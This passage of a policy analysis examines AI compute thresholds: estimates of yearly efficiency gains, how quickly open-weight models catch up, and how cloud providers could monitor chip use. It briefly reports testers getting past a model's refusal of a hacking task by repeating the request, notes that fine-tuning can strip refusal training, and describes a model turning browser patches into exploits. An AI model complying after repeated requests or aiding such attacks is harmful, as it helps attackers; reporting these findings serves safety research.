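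The fall in compute can also be estimated from prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used what providers charged to run models between April 2024 and October 2025 to work out the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming. For the models with the best combination of price and score, that cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Some of the fall came from cheaper chips and from competition. To remove these effects, the paper looks at open-weight models, which any provider can offer and which should therefore sell near cost, and divides out the decline in hardware prices. With these effects removed, the cost fell by a factor of about 3 each year.

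That figure describes inference, though, and doesn't convert directly into training compute. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, a model with a third as many parameters takes a third of the compute to train on the same text. But a developer that wants a model to be cheap to run may train a small one on much more text, which saves little or no training compute. The rate also varied with the level of ability. On the science test, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, and the price of reaching the lowest fell by a factor of only 1.7.

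### Gains that grow with scale

Experiments suggest that the proportion of compute saved by better methods differs between small and large training runs, whereas the two papers by Ho and colleagues assume it is the same. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models, swapped modern components for older ones, and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same loss. Most individual improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together, the improvements cut it by a factor of 7.9, well below the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate savings. The total remained below 100, far short of 22,000, even after including published estimates for improvements the researchers couldn't test.

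Much of the missing gain appeared in larger models. The paper's baseline is the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Developers later switched to the transformer, which processes many tokens at once. A transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. If the trend continues up to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the scale the paper uses for 2023, the first transformers would cut the compute needed by a factor of 352.

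A second improvement also matters more at large scale. In 2022, a study known as Chinchilla showed that developers had been building models with too many parameters and training them on too little text. Correcting this saves a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale, and all the other improvements the paper counts add about 2.6:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of about 2.1 a year from 2012 to 2023. Two changes whose benefit depends on how much compute a developer uses account for 88 percent of that fall, measured on a logarithmic scale. For a developer limited to 10^16 operations, methods improved by a factor of only about 20 over the same period, which is less than hardware improved in a decade.

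The measured rate can depend on the model chosen for comparison. If a company trained a larger transformer every year without inventing anything, its efficiency would seem to grow by about 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale, but it wouldn't grow at all compared with an ordinary transformer. If much of the historical gain in efficiency arose this way, a limit on training compute would also slow further gains, and developers below the limit would benefit less from new methods than the averages imply.

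The paper's weak point is that it extrapolates from small models. None of the transformers in its experiments had more than 29 million parameters, and models in use have thousands of times as many. In a review of an earlier version, Epoch AI objects that the paper extrapolates its results across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also didn't vary the training data, which may be the source of most of the improvement.

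Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on different combinations, using up to 10^19 operations. The newer text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two savings multiply, the total is a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9 a year. These were small runs, and companies' private data may have improved faster than public collections. Still, the gains from better data help explain a puzzle in Epoch AI's review. Almost six years separate OpenAI's GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, so a rate of 10 times a year implies a millionfold gain in efficiency, but the two models' designs don't look different enough to explain that.

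### The case for 60 times a year

Aaron Scher gives a much higher figure in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level on an index that averages ten common tests, he finds the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before, then draws a line through them. The slope of the line gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that level.

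Scher's weighted average across levels is about a 60-fold fall a year, so the compute needed halves every two months. The median is only 16-fold. Scher's best guess for the following year was 20-fold, rather than the number in the title, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

Scher includes distilled models, which is the right choice for judging a threshold because followers can distill. A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba also supports a high rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the compute and scored better. At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls roughly 40-fold a year.

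But the rate varies widely, with the compute needed falling by a factor of 2 a year at one ability level and almost 30,000 at another. The steepest line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with far less compute. xAI had used more compute than it needed, so the gap doesn't reflect a week's improvement in methods. One critic suspected that Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model accounted for the whole result. When Scher removed both, the average yearly factor fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so the critic withdrew the point.

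Other objections remain. Developers may have tuned newer models to do well on the tests, or the questions may have leaked into their training data. Scher also uses each reasoning model's best score, which often takes a lot of inference compute. Some of the apparent reduction in training compute is therefore a shift to inference compute.

Scher's data follow three levels of ability for more than two years, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023, and the compute needed at those levels fell by a factor of 9 to 16 a year. The data for the level with the slope of almost 30,000 cover less than seven months. Progress may have sped up, but a rate measured over a few months is a poor guide to the next three years.

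### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Period | What it compares | Distillation or reasoning training? | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 study | 2012–2023 | Loss of past models | Neither | 3 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, experiments | 2012–2023 | Loss of small models, extrapolated | Neither | 2.1 times |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Test scores of small models | Pre-training only | 1.9 times, if savings multiply |
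| Ho and colleagues, *Rosetta Stone* | To 2025 | Combined test scores | Reasoning in part | 6 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, prices | 2024–2025 | Cost of running models | Both | 3 times (inference) |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Least compute for a test score | Both | 16 or 60 times |

The three lowest estimates of training efficiency cover only pre-training, and reasoning training accounts for part of the difference between them and the higher estimates. Epoch AI's review cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on difficult science and mathematics tests as they would have from 10 times more training compute. Developers could switch to reasoning training only once, and they did so during the period Scher covers but after the 2024 study's data ends. Spread over two years, a single tenfold gain multiplies the annual rate by about 3.2, enough to raise it from 3 times a year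 to almost 10.

Test scores also tend to improve fastest on the abilities developers are currently working on. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on three measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, but progress on a fourth did not. The fourth allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions developers hadn't recently been training models for. Rates based on popular tests may therefore overstate how much easier other abilities have become to achieve.

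These estimates rest on little data. Companies rarely publish their training compute, so researchers use outside estimates for the models they can find, and a handful of models can determine the result. Epoch AI's best guess, covering all stages of training, is that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. Ten is a reasonable working figure for a threshold, because the estimate of 3 leaves out techniques that followers use and the estimate of 60 depends too much on short records.

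### New figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

All of these estimates rely on models from 2025 or earlier. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported how well the company's base models, which have only been through pre-training, predict OpenAI code they haven't seen. The measure is log-perplexity, the average loss per token, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing important new results in mathematics about 0.76.

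Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed pretraining loss figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Across 13 models, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

OpenAI's published losses are strong evidence that its pre-training improved quickly, but they don't show how much more efficient training became. A developer can reduce loss with more compute, better methods or better data, and OpenAI didn't publish how much compute it used. It attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. To measure the gain in efficiency, an outsider would need to know the compute used to train two models with the same loss. If one model reached a loss of 0.80 with 2 × 10^26 operations and a later one reached it with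 4 × 10^25, efficiency would have risen fivefold.

The sudden change may also be partly due to OpenAI catching up on delayed progress. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, projecting the recent slope forward would be a mistake.

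Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. TheZvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Reasoning training made the later model far more capable, but its loss didn't reflect this. TheZvi also relays a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief says that different developers' perplexity scores aren't directly comparable, so they can't currently show how much compute a rival needs to catch up.

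For a study of Anthropic published on November 5, METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though it considered that share very uncertain. Researchers mostly used the models as assistants rather than handing them whole projects.

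If capability starts growing twice as fast, efficiency may be growing much more than twice as fast. Anthropic's index is a version of one that Epoch AI built with the *Rosetta Stone* method, in which capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute. If a developer's training compute grows 4-fold a year and its efficiency grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 12-fold. For capability to rise twice as fast, effective compute must grow 144-fold (12 × 12) a year. If training compute still grows only 4-fold, efficiency has to grow 36-fold.

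These starting rates are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on the size of the acceleration. METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.3, the same arithmetic gives efficiency gains of about 6 times a year. Infobae adds that, by METR's own account, the index favors tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR gave little weight to staff estimates that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive.

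Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said revealing what drives the speedup would risk giving others a road map for going faster. Public models are an incomplete substitute for that evidence. TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the rate hadn't changed apart from one jump.

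METR measured progress at the frontier in one company, not how fast others catch up. But methods spread as researchers change jobs and rivals study each other's products, and followers can also use AI in their own research. AI-assisted research will therefore probably speed up catch-up too, after some delay. This makes a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed look even less safe as a planning assumption.

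### Three years at three rates

If an ability needs 10^26 operations today and the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the ability will need 10^26 ÷ r^t operations after t years.

| Fall per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Reaches 10^25 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 10 times | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 | 12 months |
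| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

At any of these rates, an American threshold of 10^26 would almost immediately stop covering new models with this ability. The European threshold of 10^25 would continue to cover them for seven months to two years.

After three years at the slowest of these rates, authorities would still be looking for a substantial cluster, while at the fastest they would have to worry about anyone with a few chips. MIRI's draft treaty would leave groups of up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. At the speed MIRI assumes, 16 chips would need more than seven years to perform the 3.7 × 10^24 operations required at the slowest rate, 72 days for the 10^23 at the middle rate, and eight hours for the 4.6 × 10^20 at the fastest. At MIRI's price of about a million dollars for 10^24 operations, the three runs would cost $3.7 million, $100,000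 and $460.

The bottom row is hard to believe as a forecast. It would require a model trained with 4.6 × 10^20 operations to match one of the largest systems of 2026, but OpenAI's GPT-3 models became competent at arithmetic only at about 2 × 10^22, more than 40 times as much. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that new methods help small training runs least, progress should slow well before that point. The middle row requires no such improvement, and it still puts the ability within reach of a small company in three years.

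All three rates are averages over general tests. The compute needed for a particular dangerous skill could fall faster, for instance if developers collect training data well suited to that skill. It could also barely fall if the skill depends on broad knowledge that only large models have.

### Data that would narrow the range

Developers already have the most useful data. For each major model, a regulator would want to know how much compute was used in pre-training and in later stages, and which models' outputs went into the training data. Researchers could then separate gains due to distillation from other gains. Companies could report this information confidentially, which would partly address Anthropic's concern about helping its rivals.

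Loss figures would be much more informative if developers measured them on the same text and published them with training compute. A company could also train a few small models with last year's methods and a few with this year's, then report how much compute each set needed to reach the same loss. That would directly measure progress for at least one developer.

Public researchers could test whether gains grow with scale by repeating the LSTM and transformer experiments with larger models. At MIRI's price, a run of 10^22 operations costs about $10,000, so a hundred would cost about $1 million. Runs of that size would nearly reach the 1.3 × 10^22 operations that Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate to.

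In late 2025, Scher predicted the least compute that would be needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp by September 29, 2026. DeepSeek's model took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations. Scher's central guess was 1.9 × 10^23, and a critic of Scher's method guessed 3 × 10^23, which would still be an almost 13-fold fall in a year. The date has passed, so anyone with reliable compute figures for the small models released by then could score both forecasts.

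A government testing institute could do the same for an ability that worries regulators, such as breaking into a standard test network. Each year, it could record the smallest training run that produced a model able to do this, while holding inference compute fixed.

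## Whether training compute still indicates danger

If the compute needed to produce a given ability keeps falling, a fixed threshold will eventually miss most models with that ability. The threshold could still give early warning. If the developers with the most compute usually reach new abilities first, officials who examine the largest training runs will see a dangerous ability while few other companies can reproduce it.

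### Why the largest developers usually get there first

Cheaper training helps rich and poor developers at the same time, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain. They write the performance p of a developer's model as:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here, i is the money the developer invests, f_h converts money into operations at the current price of hardware, and f_a converts operations into performance using current methods. Both conversions improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

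The improvement makes a given level of performance cheaper to reach, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). It also lets a given budget buy better performance, so the developers with the most money can reach levels no one has reached before (the performance effect).

Suppose a leader spends $200 million on a training run and a follower spends $2 million. At MIRI's figure of about $1 million per 10^24 operations, the leader can afford 2 × 10^26 operations and the follower 2 × 10^24. Suppose also that a dangerous ability requires 10^27 operations with today's methods, that this requirement falls by a factor of 10 each year, and that budgets and hardware prices stay the same.

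| Time | Operations the ability requires | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute | Who can build it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^27 | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^24 | Nobody |
| After 1 year | 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^25 | Leader |
| After 2 years | 10^25 | 2 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^26 | Leader |
| After 3 years | 10^24 | 2 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^27 | Both |

The follower arrives two years after the leader. If R is the ratio of their budgets and r is the yearly fall in the compute needed, the delay in years is:

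log R ÷ log r = log 100 ÷ log 10 = 2

With a threefold yearly fall, the delay would be about four years, and with a 60-fold fall, just over one. The leader's runs are always above the American threshold of 10^26, while the follower's never reach the European threshold of 10^25. Under either threshold, officials would therefore have two years' notice of the ability but would then miss the follower completely.

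Real leaders may have a larger advantage than this. Pilz and colleagues note that AI companies' spending on compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest developers, and that these companies increasingly keep their methods secret. OpenAI described the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Some methods, like the transformer, help mainly in large models, so a developer without much compute may never discover them. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) tested three improvements that help models of any size and found that together they cut the compute needed by a factor of only 3.5.

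*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) provides the best statistical evidence for compute as a filter. It analyzes 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and finds that higher training compute explains 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance at the frontier. Differences between companies have a smaller effect.

But a model can be first and still fall below the threshold. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150 on a general index of capability and took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train. Grok 4, released a month earlier, scores 147 and took an estimated 5 × 10^26. Both compute estimates are speculative, and the scores are too close to rank the models with confidence. But if the estimates are roughly right, one of the most capable models of August 2025 was below the American threshold but above the European one.

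The leader's advantage also shrinks when an ability has a ceiling. Programs that recognize handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and bigger budgets have improved them almost not at all since then. If a dangerous ability has a similar ceiling, followers' models will eventually match the leader's at it.

### How much time the lead gives defenders

The two-year delay in the example applies only if the follower has to train its own model. Most people who want a capable model can instead wait for a developer to release one with open weights. Epoch AI finds that, since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

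*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested the hacking ability of two Chinese open-weight models in mid-2026. They were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. A later analysis, summarized on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for a newer model in October 2026.

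*How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, finds that open models are further behind on tests whose questions aren't public. Since public tests can overstate what newer models can do, the delay is probably longer than four months for some abilities.

| What the comparison covers | Source | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
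| Short hacking tasks, mid-2026 | AISI | 4 to 5 months |
| Attacks on a simulated company network, mid-2026 | AISI | Just under 7 months for the better model |
| Hacking index, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| Nine public tests | *How far behind are open models* | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private tests | *How far behind are open models* | 8 to 10 months |
| Models that run on one gaming card, August 2025 | Epoch AI | 6 to 12 months |

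The last row concerns a graphics card that cost under $2,500, and controls on large data centers wouldn't cover it. Epoch AI cautions that developers often tune small models for particular tests, so the delay in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

AISI treats the delay as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A few months is a short head start at the current rate of progress. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length of hacking task a frontier model can complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model 4 to 7 months behind the leader can reliably complete tasks about a third to a half as long.

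That may be enough time to find and fix a software flaw, but people also have to install the fix. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Publishing a fix shows an attacker where the flaw is, so defenders who update slowly can be worse off.

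People disagree about whether open models help attackers or defenders more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used one to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

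Biology looks worse for defenders. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. Governments could instead screen orders for synthetic DNA and control laboratory equipment, but four months is little time to set up such a system from nothing, so it would have to be in place before the ability appeared.

Preparation time also starts only when somebody notices the ability. A developer that tests carelessly, or keeps a bad result to itself, shortens the defenders' preparation time as well as its own. Under S. 5616, even the first official review could take 90 days, which is most of a four-month lead.

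### What the training total leaves out

Several trends are making training compute a less reliable guide to what a model can do. One is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Models trained this way learn to write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

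Epoch AI finds that these reasoning models brought a one-time jump in ability and have since improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Reinforcement learning and inference compute increased over the same few months, so the data don't show how much each contributed. The evidence comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. A computer can also check much of hacking, because an attack either gets into the system or doesn't. Developers may therefore need less extra compute to improve hacking ability than to improve general ability.

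California's SB 53 counts reinforcement learning toward the training total, but it doesn't count the reasoning a finished model does for its users. Take a model that uses 40 billion parameters for each token. Writing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 8 × 10^10, so a 1,000-token answer takes 8 × 10^13. If the model writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning and makes 100 attempts, the total is:

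2 × (4 × 10^10) × 10^5 × 100 = 8 × 10^17 FLOP

That is ten thousand times as much compute as the short answer, but an H100 running at the rate used earlier would finish in about half an hour. Attackers can afford this, since a run of 100 million tokens on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with a leading closed model and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked order and Britain's voluntary code, all of which attach duties to the computation used to train a model but not to the computation used to run it. The AI Act does cover most systems that a company uses only internally, but nobody has worked out how its duties should apply to the way those systems run. In an illustration not based on measurements, Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one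 pass might need only 10^24 in a model that samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. If those figures are right, a developer could build the second model without crossing any current threshold for general-purpose models except the EU's 10^23 for basic duties.

Ansari also rejects the claim that training compute determines ability at the frontier. This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks compute is the only cause, but it is hard to reconcile with the 80 to 90 percent found in the study of 809 models. Both could be partly right, since the study's data end in 2025 and inference has become more important since then. Ansari still considers thresholds useful for a first screening. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for rules.

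Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, also weakens the link between training compute and danger. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a developer with little compute can invent better methods, copy those of the leading companies, or use the leaders' models to produce training data. According to figures collected by Epoch AI, a Qwen model with about 33 billion parameters scored 47 percent on a test of graduate-level science in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek had trained a Qwen model of the same size on the outputs of its R1 reasoning model, and it scored 62 percent. The formula C ≈ 6ND counts only the student model's parameters and training text, so it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model.

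Together, such methods can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a capable model. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 148 on Epoch AI's index, level with Grok 4, which was released six months earlier. Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly one eighty-sixth of the estimated compute for Grok 4. If regulators looked only at training compute, they would examine Grok 4 closely, while Kimi K2.5 would have no top-tier duties in Europe and no duties at all under the American state laws.

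Fine-tuning can also make a model more dangerous, for example by removing its training to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning Kimi K2.5 with 1 percent of its original training compute would take 5.8 × 10^22 operations and cost about $58,000 at MIRI's price. AISI's testers often didn't need fine-tuning to get past refusals. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, they repeated the request a few times until it complied.

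Some harms don't require a large model. *Small models, big threats* (2026) studies models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which people can increasingly run on cheap hardware. It finds that campaigns to harm society need only modest compute, and that safety frameworks built around high-compute models are poorly suited to these threats.

Specialized biology models are the hardest case for any threshold. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 operations, which a single H100 could perform in about three days. That was a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same period. Pilz and colleagues think similar design tools could play a crucial part in developing a weapon, though they don't call AlphaFold itself one. Biden's threshold for biology models was 10^23, a thousand times too high to cover AlphaFold. Lowering the threshold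 to 10^20 would cover a huge number of harmless models, so regulators would do better to identify biology models by their training data and purpose. Pilz and colleagues still expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general-purpose models.

### When an able model doesn't cause harm

A model can pass difficult tests and still be of little help to someone who wants to do harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this question in biology, a randomized trial. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

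The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27 percent to complete it with AI and 12 percent without.

AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69 percent grew cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Their range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could also have had no effect. The models often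 gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

One of the available models was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which CSIS counts among the three known to exceed the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Access to it and several other frontier models did not measurably increase the number of novices who finished. A licensing authority therefore has reason to test what people can do with a model before treating its training compute, or its score on a written test, as proof of danger.

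The trial doesn't show that current models are safe. It tested models from mid-2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since. So few people finished that the researchers had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. They also supplied the materials, simplified some tasks and recruited only novices, while an expert might get much more out of the same model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The result also has little bearing on hacking, where an AI agent can carry out the whole attack without a person having to learn laboratory skills.

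### What would show that compute has failed as a filter

The clearest evidence against compute thresholds would be a dangerous ability that appeared in a model below the threshold before any larger model had it. A small model that matches an older large one shows only that abilities spread, which supporters of thresholds already accept. One such case might be due to luck or an unusual field such as protein design, but several among general-purpose models would mean that officials were watching the wrong developers.

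Suppose ten models can break into a standard test network. If the first three to gain this ability were above the compute threshold and the other seven were below it, the threshold still provided a warning, which it would have failed to do if the first three had been below it. The order matters less for a license meant to keep the ability off the market, because even in the first case the seven smaller models would not need one. A compute threshold is therefore easier to defend as a trigger for reporting and testing than as a trigger for licensing.

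Researchers could also repeat the analysis of 809 models on models released in 2026, using tests of hacking or biology instead of general ability. If training compute explained little of the difference between models released at about the same time, there would be no good reason to start with the largest ones. The researchers would have to include models below the threshold to find out what it misses, and give every model the same inference compute, as AISI does with its token limits.

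The delay before open-weight models catch up is worth tracking for the same reason. If it fell below three months, an ability could become publicly available before officials finished a 90-day review of the first model to show it. Training compute might still identify the right model to review, but the review would end too late to contain the ability.

Epoch AI's table has capability scores for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but no training compute estimates for any of them. Without those estimates, independent researchers can't yet tell whether the most capable models of 2026 also used the most training compute.

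## What cloud providers and data centers can reveal about hardware use

Outsiders can only estimate how much compute went into most leading models, but the companies that own the chips have records. Many AI developers rent chips from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which have to know how many chips each customer uses, and for how long, to bill them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving these providers duties like those of banks, which check customers' identities, keep records and report suspicious transactions.

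Electricity meters, satellite images and inspectors can add to what providers know. All these sources work with the chips already in data centers.

| Source | What it shows | Who holds the data | What stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Cloud provider | Code, data and the purpose of the work |
| Know-your-customer checks | Who the customer is and who owns it | Cloud provider | What the customer runs |
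| Workload classification | Whether chips are probably training a model, running one or doing something else | Cloud provider, or an inspector with a sensor | Code, training data and model weights |
| Electricity use | Roughly how much hardware is running; possibly training, if the meter is fast enough | Utility, site operator or inspector | Customers' identities, code and data |
| Satellite and thermal images | Where large, hot buildings are | Governments and imaging companies | Everything inside the building |
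| On-site inspection | How many chips there are and how they are connected | Inspectors and the site operator | Code and data, unless the rules grant access |

### Counting chip-hours

A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the rate used earlier for Nvidia's H100, a run at the American threshold takes:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

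A cluster of 30,000 such chips would need about 96 days.

A provider could set a warning at, for example, a quarter of that total, or about 17 million chip-hours. The warning would come after 24 days and leave another 72 to find out what the customer was doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal of this kind by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, in which the provider adds up chip-hours without looking at the customer's code or data. If a regulator used the European threshold of 10^25, the same cluster would finish the run in under ten days, and a warning at a quarter of the total would come on the third day.

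The conversion depends on how much useful work each chip does. Heim and colleagues give an example of 60,000 H100s running for 90 days, or about 130 million chip-hours, which implies that each chip does roughly half the useful work assumed here. At the faster rate MIRI assumes, 28 million chip-hours would be enough, so a warning set at 34.5 million (half of 69 million) would arrive after the run had finished. A cautious regulator would therefore base the warning on the fastest rate a skilled developer could reach and accept that less efficient customers will trigger it early.

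Even an accurate count of chip-hours gives only an upper limit on the size of a training run. Rented chips may sit idle, and a customer could use 69 million chip-hours on one huge run, ten smaller ones or a popular chatbot. Billing records can therefore rule out a large run more reliably than they can prove one. A customer that has used only 5 million chip-hours can't have completed a run of 10^26 operations on that provider's H100s.

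### Checking who the customer is

A know-your-customer check connects those chip-hours to a real company. Providers already collect names, addresses, payment details and the internet addresses from which customers log in, but customers can fake much of this information. Because few customers can afford tens of thousands of chips, Heim and colleagues think providers could investigate each one that can as thoroughly as banks investigate high-risk clients, including who ultimately owns it. Providers could exempt smaller customers from this investigation.

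The provider could also ask what a large customer plans to run and, if the law required a license, refuse to supply the chips until the customer produced one. That would make it harder for a developer to train a model without applying for a license. Providers can already cut off a customer's account, so they wouldn't need new technology to enforce such a rule.

Reporting foreign customers raises a privacy problem. The EU's top court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, and a duty to report European customers to Washington could be challenged in the same court. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could instead report to the allied government where the customer is based, which would then share some of the information with Washington.

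### Telling training from other work

Large training runs keep thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate for weeks, with heavy traffic between the chips and little to or from the internet. Workload classification uses patterns like this to infer what a cluster is doing without reading the customer's code. In six interviews with commercial providers, Heim and colleagues learned that providers often already collect the measurements this requires, in order to keep their services running efficiently.

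These measurements don't show what data a model is being trained on, so a provider couldn't have used them to enforce President Biden's lower threshold for biology models.

The most commonly cited accuracy figure, 95 percent, comes from data collected on MIT Supercloud, a research computing cluster. Heim and colleagues describe it as accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes it as accuracy at identifying AI training. The original experiment tested something narrower. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, ran 3,430 deep-learning jobs and labeled each with the type of neural network involved. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, then identified the type from readings such as memory use,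 temperature and power. Every job was AI training, so the experiment did not test whether the classifier could distinguish training from other workloads.

Heim and colleagues have reservations about the result. The researchers ran the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware and probably with more uniform software and data than jobs on a commercial cloud would have. Even a 5 percent error rate might be too high. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, ten of them undeclared training runs. A classifier with that error rate would flag nine or ten of the undeclared runs and about 50 innocent jobs. The provider could investigate some 60 alarms, but it couldn't report them all as violations, because most would be false.

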